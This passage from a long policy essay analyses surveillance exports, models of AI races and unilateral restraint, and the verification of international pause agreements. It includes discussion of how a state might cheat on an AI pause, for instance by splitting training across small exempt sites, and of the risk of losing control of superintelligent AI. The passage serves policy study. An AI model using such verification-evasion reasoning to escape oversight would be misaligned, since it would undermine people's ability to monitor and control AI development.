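| From all other exporters | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Nearly two thirds of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies came from sellers outside China and the United States, some of them European. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, which city governments buy to watch streets and traffic. It had 124 deals, compared with China's 158. The figures are only a rough measure of who equips the police, because they count deals regardless of size, include sales to private companies, and may miss deals that sellers didn't disclose.

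An American withdrawal would therefore remove less than a tenth of the deals with these governments and leave many other suppliers, much as buyers of Russian reactors often had little need of a Western builder. A European withdrawal might remove more, especially in smart city systems, but Chinese companies already sell those too. The best evidence of displacement would be what buyers did after losing a supplier, which the study does not track. Three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, have policies that restrict such sales, the earliest from 2018. American exports leaned more towards mature democracies before 2018 than over the whole period, which suggests that the three companies' restraint did not noticeably change who bought American technology.

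### Is the Chinese substitute worse?

If Chinese systems helped governments repress people more than Western ones do, a Western withdrawal could make repression worse. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examined transfers of technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. To estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without the transfer, the study used a weighted combination of countries that had not received one. Huawei's technology made digital repression easier in autocracies, but the study found no effect in democracies, which more often have privacy laws and courts that can punish officials.

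This is good evidence that the buyer matters, but it compares Huawei's technology with no transfer rather than with a Western alternative. Beraja and colleagues come closer to that comparison. In autocracies and weak democracies, buying Chinese surveillance AI during unrest was associated with a decline in the fairness of elections. Buying American surveillance AI was associated with a decline of similar size, although that estimate is less certain. They do not claim that the technology caused either decline, since a government that wants more control may buy cameras and rig elections at the same time. Still, none of this evidence shows that k is far above 1 for a Chinese replacement.

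They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that bought more Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

### "If I don't sell it, someone else will"

A company that sells surveillance systems to a repressive government can argue that refusing would change nothing, because the government would buy from a competitor. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He distinguished it from a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

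Glover answered the excuse about small contributions by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit noticeably reduces anyone's lunch, but together they leave the village hungry. Glover concluded that each is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to a company that supplies only the cameras, or only the software, for a system that tracks dissidents. But it does not refute the claim that someone else will sell if the company refuses. If another bandit would replace any who stayed home, the villagers would go hungry whatever one bandit decided.

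One reply is that competitors seldom offer a perfect substitute. Suppose a system would do one unit of harm a year for ten years, and that, if a European company refused to sell it, there would be an 80 per cent chance of a competitor supplying an equivalent one a year later. Refusing would cut the expected harm from 10 units to 7.2, even though a competitor would probably step in. A more expensive substitute would reduce the harm further, because a police force with a fixed budget could afford fewer cameras. But if the competitor's system were one and a half times as harmful, the expected harm would be 10.8 units, and refusing would do more damage than selling.

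The evidence does not show which of these is typical. The median contract was worth $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for others. However, Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals, and they do not know how much equipment each deal covered. A seller who claims that a company that replaced it would be worse should at least be able to name the safeguards that it offers and a competitor does not, such as a right to switch off the system if the police misuse it.

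Another reply is that taking part can be wrong even when it doesn't change the outcome. A dealer in stolen goods cannot excuse himself by pointing to the dealer next door. Glover discussed the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn's version of this view, that a person can refuse to let evil enter the world through him even if he cannot keep it out. Glover, who judged actions mainly by their consequences, was wary of it. Someone who refuses in order to avoid personal guilt may leave the victims worse off, and they have little reason to admire him.

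His objection holds only when refusing to sell makes things worse. If the substitute is just as good and just as quick, refusing does not hurt the victims, and the seller loses only its profit. This weakens the defence, because a company that says its sale makes no difference to anyone else has admitted that it is selling for the money. The EU is in a similar position when it lets companies export systems that its own police may not use. Ending those exports might protect few people abroad, but unless the substitutes were worse, Europe would lose little more than the sales.

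Governments could also make it harder for buyers to find a substitute. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) want regulation that lets facial recognition spread for ordinary commercial uses without helping autocrats, and the longer study suggests modelling it on existing controls on dual-use goods and on products made with child labour. Such controls would be most effective for specialised tools that few companies can make, and least effective for cameras and standard face-matching software, which a police force can buy from dozens of countries.

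## When one country's restraint in AI hands ground to less careful rivals

When a company stops selling surveillance systems, people can see who replaced it from the next contract. A country deciding whether to stop developing frontier AI would have to guess how its rivals would respond, because no country has tried it and the companies that paused in 2026 did so only for weeks. Economists and philosophers have tried to predict the effects with models of the race. In most of these models, one competitor's restraint lowers the danger, though by much less than a common rule would. Under some assumptions, that restraint raises the danger.

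### Two older models of acting alone

Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. For each team, a disaster is worth 0, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing.

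If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough precautions that the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own to overtake. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a longer lead makes the race safer and more enmity makes it more dangerous. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

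Now suppose that this leader takes every possible precaution, whatever its rival does. The second team can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, so the risk falls from 60 to about 20 per cent. But a leader that is 0.4 ahead would already have a safety level of 0.8. If it takes every precaution instead, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the risk rises from 20 to about 40 per cent. A leader more than 0.5 ahead could take every precaution and still win, because the second team would rather lose safely than run the risk needed to overtake. In this model, therefore, restraint by the leader alone raises the risk when the leader is far enough ahead to be careful already, but not far enough to be sure of winning.

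*Global Environmental Problems* (1991), by the economist Michael Hoel, describes a similar problem when one country cuts its pollution by more than is in its own interest. If countries act separately, the others pollute somewhat more, because each extra tonne now does them less harm, but this offsets only part of the cut. If one country cuts 10 tonnes and the others add 4, the total still falls by 6. However, if the countries then negotiate an agreement, the early cut can leave the world total higher than if the country had waited. The others already have part of what they wanted, so they can hold out for an agreement that requires smaller cuts from them. A country that gave up frontier AI before talks with its rivals might weaken its bargaining position in the same way.

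### Three laboratories and one shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three equally matched AI companies. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides once what share of its computing power to use for research into stronger models. Another 5 per cent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. When all three companies use 50 per cent for research into stronger models, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe along the way.

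The 18-month and 75 per cent inputs are illustrative judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either.

In the model, danger comes from running capable systems and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge grows with time and reduces both dangers. A slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed at that level. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from a month's delay the value of a month, V. If V is 8.3 per cent and all three companies delay by a month, a 25 per cent chance of getting through safely rises to about 27 per cent.

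A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all, but only one wins a commercial prize for leading the market. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by about 1.08, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning instead of 33.

Suppose that one company considers delaying by a month while its two rivals keep their pace. Let N be the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The company weighs three effects:

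- Its money arrives later, which costs it r, or 0.25 per cent of its expected value.
- Its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth one and a half times what the company expects to gain in total, so this costs it 2.5 per cent, or κ(N−1)π/N.
- The danger falls by V/N, because this company causes only a third of it.

The delay pays if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

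V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or 8.25 per cent a month. Under a common rule, all three companies delay together, so the full V counts, nobody's odds change, and the hurdle is only r, or 0.25 per cent. Racing companies therefore refuse months of delay that would be worth up to 33 times what they cost the industry.

The common rule that would be best for the three companies cuts research to 0.06 per cent of computing power. It lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay the companies by at most a year, the risk would be 47 per cent. Gan does not count gains and losses to anyone outside the companies.

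The hurdle is high partly by assumption, because Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend 50 per cent on research, as in the worked example. The model can therefore show how strong the pull of the prize must be to explain such a race, but not that the real pull is that strong.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one company to a lower research share and lets the other two respond:

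| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Restraint by one company achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what the same restraint by all three would. It lowers the risk in every case, and the rivals also slow down a little.

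The rivals slow down because a company that has almost stopped is no longer much of a competitor. Each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, their hurdle falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 per cent a month. Their slowing explains only a small part of the fall in risk from 75 to 57 per cent. If they had kept their research at 50 per cent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, because the restrained company no longer adds its own third of the danger.

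The rivals could also speed up. When one company drops back, the contest between the others becomes closer, so each month of head start changes their chances more. Gan finds that the stronger effect depends on the ratio of the prize to the value each company keeps whether or not it wins. If one of N companies slows down slightly, the rivals slow down when this ratio is above N(N−2) and speed up when it is below. That threshold is 3 for three companies and 15 for five, so rivals are more likely to speed up in a crowded race. Gan's example has three companies and a ratio of exactly 3, so a slight slowdown by one company has no effect on the others.

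The model also leaves out the usual ways restraint backfires. Each company's computing power grows at a fixed rate, so rivals cannot buy the chips that the restrained company no longer needs. They also cannot hire its engineers, and customers do not affect the outcome. In the earlier displacement formula, this sets d, the share of the activity that others take up, to zero. Gan also assumes that every company is equally careful. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, a competitor replaced it within hours, so a more realistic model would probably show a worse result for a company that holds back alone.

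The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. Without that growth, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not be worth having. A lower estimate of the danger changes the size of the results but not their order. If a full-speed race carries a 25 per cent risk, a common rule lowers it to 4 per cent, and the racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, companies would not settle on 50 per cent however strong or weak the competition, because discounting and the shared danger alone would push them past it.

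### A country with a follower six months behind

A government can bind all the companies on its territory, but not a foreign rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same account of danger to a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's discoveries. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less as the follower catches up.

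A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than six months. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by (1+u)ln(1+u)/u, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower relies almost entirely on its own research, u is close to 0 and it catches up in six months. If diffusion and its own research are equal, catching up takes a little over eight months, and if diffusion is about four times as large, it takes twelve.

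Gan uses twelve months, but this too is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan works backwards from it to conclude that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the real share is much lower, a leader that halts has much less time.

In displacement, a follower takes over the work that a leader abandons. Diffusion has the opposite effect, because a follower that depends on the leader's discoveries slows down when the leader stops.

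Gan compares several policies for the leader while the follower keeps racing. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country, under two assumptions about how the race ends:

| Leader's policy | If the danger ends when the first country finishes | If both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
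| 12-month pause, with research computing moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all computing moved to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% research and 25% safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |

The last two policies make the leader's own work safer. Without a foreign rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68. But with the follower racing, both policies raise the risk for the world in the first column. They slow the leader most towards the end, when its models are most capable and dangerous. The follower then catches up, and both countries spend longer working with very dangerous systems. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in an open race to 47 under the ceiling.

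The rule about older models resembles the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose on American companies. This result is a reason to worry about that waiting period if it binds nobody in China. An early pause does much better because both countries' systems are still fairly weak while the leader waits.

How much a lone pause helps depends on whether the leader, once it finishes, can also end the danger from the follower, perhaps by intervening against it. The first column assumes it can. In the second column, the follower continues until it finishes too, and a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. The ceiling no longer looks harmful in that column because the risk was already 99 per cent. A government considering a lone pause would therefore need some idea of how it would deal with its rival's AI afterwards.

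A foreign follower also limits how far a country can slow its own companies. The research share of 0.06 per cent that suits three companies with no outside rival would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. To stay ahead for good, the leader must keep its research share at about 0.86 per cent or more.

### When stopping pays even if the rival races

One country's restraint can reduce the danger and still be a bad choice for that country. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when pausing serves a state's own interest. In their model, two states are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. Each can race or "pause", which here means taking every precaution and therefore moving more slowly. A pausing state can still win, and its victory carries no risk of losing control of the system,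 whereas a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, with ruinous results for both states.

A safe win is worth 1. The harm from losing control, C, is measured in the same unit, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. In the model, Δ is the size of the lead, W is how much worse it is to lose than to win, and σ is how uncertain the outcome is. In the paper's basic case, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, which means the loser gets nothing.

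Depending on these values, the states find themselves in one of four situations. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following ranges of C for the basic case:

| Situation | What the states do | C if the rivals are level | C if one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
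| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The threshold for pausing even if the rival races is:

C ≥ (sW/(1−s)) × (e^B − 1) × (probability of losing an even-handed race) − 1

Here s, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, is 0.85, and B, which equals (1−s)/σ, is 1.5. In an even-handed race both states make the same choice, so evenly matched rivals each have a 0.5 probability of losing. The right-hand side is then 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9.

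The threshold is high because pausing alone does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe when the two states are equals. A state that pauses while its rival races cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent because the rival usually wins. A state would have to consider a catastrophe extremely bad to accept a much larger chance of defeat in return for that reduction. A government that expected losing control of AI to mean human extinction might easily accept it.

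But the exact threshold is not very reliable, because it falls from 8.9 to 2.2 if σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The model also uses one number for both the danger of racing and the time a state loses by being careful. If the danger is 5 per cent instead of 15, the threshold for level rivals falls to about 5.2, so states would stop more readily when racing is less dangerous. That makes sense only if safe development also gets faster as the danger falls.

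Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. This is evidence that people worry about AI, but weak evidence that governments fear a catastrophe more than losing to a rival. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

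### An experiment with people instead of formulas

In models of AI races, competitors calculate which choice serves them best. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more money in that round whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units.

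A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a separate test of risk attitudes to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent version later.

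The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that, among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players seem to have responded to caution with caution at least some of the time, which is mildly encouraging for a country thinking of showing restraint first.

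The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again if they were behind. All the pairs also competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

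The experiment is least informative about lone restraint, the most important problem here, because a player who took risks could lose only its own earnings. In the three-laboratory model, a catastrophe at one company ruins all three. An experiment on lone restraint would need this shared risk, along with some pairs in which one player had to choose Safe throughout.

### The case against racing and the reply to it

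Supporters of racing often reason as if the contest were a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view before attacking it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. The payoffs below show only how each side ranks the outcomes, with country A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
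|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country is better off racing whatever the other does. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of this view, including that AGI may be possible soon, but they dispute the payoffs of racing. They argue that racing makes it more likely that people lose control of AI, and that it gives a country that fears domination a reason to attack before its rival builds AGI. The first country to build AGI may also not be able to dominate the rest. And a country can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. They conclude that racing is generally in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

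Their argument is stronger against starting a race than in favour of stopping alone. Suppose that the added dangers reduce the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and that of racing together from 2 to 1. A country should now hold back if its rival does, because mutual restraint yields 3 and racing alone yields 2.5. But it should still race if its rival races, because racing together yields 1 and holding back alone yields 0. This is the Trust situation in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

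Those who favour racing reply that the rival is already racing. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, says that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It notes that shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a path to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue instead that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their judgement is not independent of that paper's.

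One company's plans are weak evidence of what the Chinese government intends. But even a China that is not racing today might speed up if an American pause put the lead within its reach. Evidence of how Chinese companies and ministries changed their spending during a long American pause would be far more useful than either side's reading of current plans.

Supporters of racing have another reply, which would also undermine the models. Safety researchers may need the most capable AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, a country that stops building stronger systems will also learn less about controlling them. Gan assumes instead that safety knowledge grows just as fast during a pause. Much of the fall from 80 to 29 per cent depends on that assumption, and if it is wrong, a lone pause achieves much less.

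### Conditions that decide whether lone restraint helps

- A long lead makes stopping alone more effective. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that is 0.2 ahead still wins 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while its rival races. This cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to less than 6 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for level rivals. A middling lead can be treacherous, as the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows, if the leader was already using it to be careful.
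- A country has more time if its rival depends on its discoveries and it can keep them from leaking. In the two-country model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. A pause that used all the extra time would leave a risk of 18 per cent instead of 29, provided that the danger ends when the first country finishes.
- The rival's care matters most if the rival will finish too. A 12-month pause by the leader then leaves a risk of 94 per cent, but only 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does. If the follower stays slower but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 47 per cent. A country that stops alone therefore has good reason to share what it learns about safety, even with a rival.
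- Shared harm limits how well a country can protect itself. In the three-laboratory model, a company that almost stops its research still faces a 57 per cent risk, mostly from its rivals' work. If each company suffered only from its own catastrophes, the same restraint would cut its risk from about 37 to 2 per cent.
- A smaller prize for being first makes restraint easier for everyone. If arriving early did not improve a company's odds in Gan's model, the three companies would slow down without any rule, and the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. Between level states in the other model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 5.9.

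## What an agreement between rivals would have to do

A common rule makes an AI race much safer than one competitor's restraint does, but nobody can impose such a rule on sovereign rivals. They have to agree to it, and each then has a reason to break it, because a country that secretly carries on can overtake one that has stopped. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme while bound by the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections. An agreement on AI would hold only if each side could detect a breach and respond before it became decisive. The time available to do this is called the response window.

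In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long rivals would have to pause AI development. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop developing stronger AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. If both comply, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in an open race to 2.3 per cent, assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes.

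### What it costs to deter a cheat

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and its rival gets 3.2. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

Monitoring makes a secret advance a gamble. If inspectors find the programme within the response window, the other country restarts its own development, and the cheat gets only 1.0, the payoff in an open race. If they don't, it gets 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of discovery lowers the cheat's expected payoff to 2.5, which is no better than complying. With a 12-month window, inspectors must be able to find a secret programme in 31 months on average. With a six-month window, they would have to be twice as fast.

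Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The shortest window that can support an agreement is therefore:

w = η/(C − R) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

C is the payoff from cooperating, R is the payoff from racing, and T is the payoff from an unanswered breach. The monitoring cost, η, is 27 for a detection rate of one finding a month. The result is 27/1.5 × ln(2.2/1.5), or 6.89 months.

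At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the agreement can work. But both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The follower stays equally far behind as long as it complies, yet a secret programme would close the gap faster the later it began:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
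|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, adequate monitoring would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would agree to it. Inspections that take ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

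Other assumptions move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research, and inspectors check that it does | 25.5 |
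| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Both countries will then pay for more monitoring and have less to gain by cheating. In the last row of the table, the follower could catch up in 4.4 months, so rivals with a small gap between them need cheaper or faster monitoring before they can agree.

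### How far to trust the model

The dates are much less reliable than the idea of a shrinking window. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and the payoffs assume milder risks than the simulated race does. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by restarting the race, because the race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research eventually makes the threat credible, but the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed race carries only a 25 per cent risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost at once.

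The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The breach matters only if the follower can use its brief lead, for example to attack or make a threat. Even when monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would escape timely discovery 68 per cent of the time. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, though a false alarm could end a real agreement. Both countries may also keep racing after they sign, because that remains a stable outcome.

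Gan counts the money and effort that inspections take but not the harm of exposing secrets to a rival. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how to steal its models or where to bomb it. Suppose this exposure lowers each country's payoff by 0.5, a third of its gain from cooperating. The shortest workable window then rises from 6.89 to 10.3 months, and the agreement runs out just before month 6. A loss above about 0.64 would prevent the agreement from starting. Methods that show what a chip is doing without revealing the model could therefore matter as much as cheaper inspections.

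### Training runs leave something to count

Large training runs are the easiest use of AI to verify because they need many specialised chips in one place and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines agreements based on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The parties could define it as the total number of operations in a training run or as the speed of a group of chips. They would then track the relevant chips, inspect the sites and control exports. The study covers only technical feasibility and only specialised AI chips, so it does not address whether governments would accept the intrusion or whether ordinary graphics chips could do the same work.

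Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. A data centre that runs AI models for customers may also be able to train a forbidden model, and shutting it down as a precaution could cut off valuable services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore explores ways to let permitted work continue while ruling out large training runs. One hope is to use chips that run finished models well but train new ones very inefficiently, though some current chips of this kind are still too capable of training.

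Exempting data centres too small for a large training run could save inspectors effort, but it could also leave a loophole, because developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one run among several sites. If the rules exempted sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, a cheat could link fifty sites of 900 chips each and train on 45,000.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem, because they reduce the computing power that a given model needs. If they halve it every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,100 in five years, so the threshold would have to keep falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning large training runs and also research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would be much harder to check than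 the ban on training runs, because a small team can develop an algorithm without a building that anyone would notice.

### Weapons and surveillance leave much less

A compute threshold would not help with autonomous weapons, because a small onboard computer may be enough to run them. Inspecting the weapons would provide little assurance of compliance either, since an army can install new software after the inspectors leave. The expert group in Geneva, which now has two years to draft an instrument, therefore faces a harder verification problem than negotiators on frontier AI would.

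An agreement could require armies to record who approved each attack, which might help investigators after a war. But a country at war is unlikely to show those records to its enemy, and it could falsify them. Some limits, such as a ban on building certain large unmanned weapons, are easier to check, but they would not cover most of the small drones now in use. An army that kept the software in reserve could respond to a breach quickly, but it would first have to prove that the breach happened.

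Surveillance also runs on software, but countries have less need to verify each other's limits on it. If China breaks a promise not to use facial recognition on its own citizens, the breach gives it no obvious means of attacking Austria, so Austria can keep its own limits without needing time to respond to a breach. Journalists, courts and local residents are better placed than foreign inspectors to find abuses, at least where they are free to investigate.

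### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is the most detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The group presents it as a recommendation, and in its scenario the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the two countries make the agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

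*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's contributors, explains how the two countries could cooperate without trusting each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so both governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers. Sales records would help the governments find chips already in use, as would the fact that huge data centres are easy to see. Both countries would then move their chips to data centres that the other side could audit. The contributor estimates that the monitoring equipment is one or two years from being ready. Companies could keep training models up to a capability limit, which both countries would raise at the same time.

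The project expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a country using the other 1.5 per cent for a secret military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's model, a follower doing its own research with the equivalent of 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power catches up with a paused leader in a year. That follower only has to draw level and can learn from the leader's discoveries. Still, the difference between the estimates shows that the time a violator would need depends heavily on what counts as a decisive breach.

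Control over new chips may matter more than finding the old ones. The window in Gan's example shrinks because the cheat can use a growing stock of chips. If a secret programme could never add to its computing power, the catch-up time under Gan's equations would be about 15 months whenever the programme began, unless algorithms improved. Plan A needs a limit like this because its five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example.

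The contributor argues that China might accept because it has similar fears about losing control of AI, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. An American government might refuse because the same tie would end its lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The US and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit frontier AI. In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before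 release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that before the incident channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, perhaps starting with AI agents that break into computer systems in the other country. The channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal a secret training run, because each government would be reporting on itself.

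Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The word "major" may also exclude most of the strikes for which armies want autonomy. There seems to be no public report of a separate round of the dialogue in November.

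### Why an agreement may fail, or do harm

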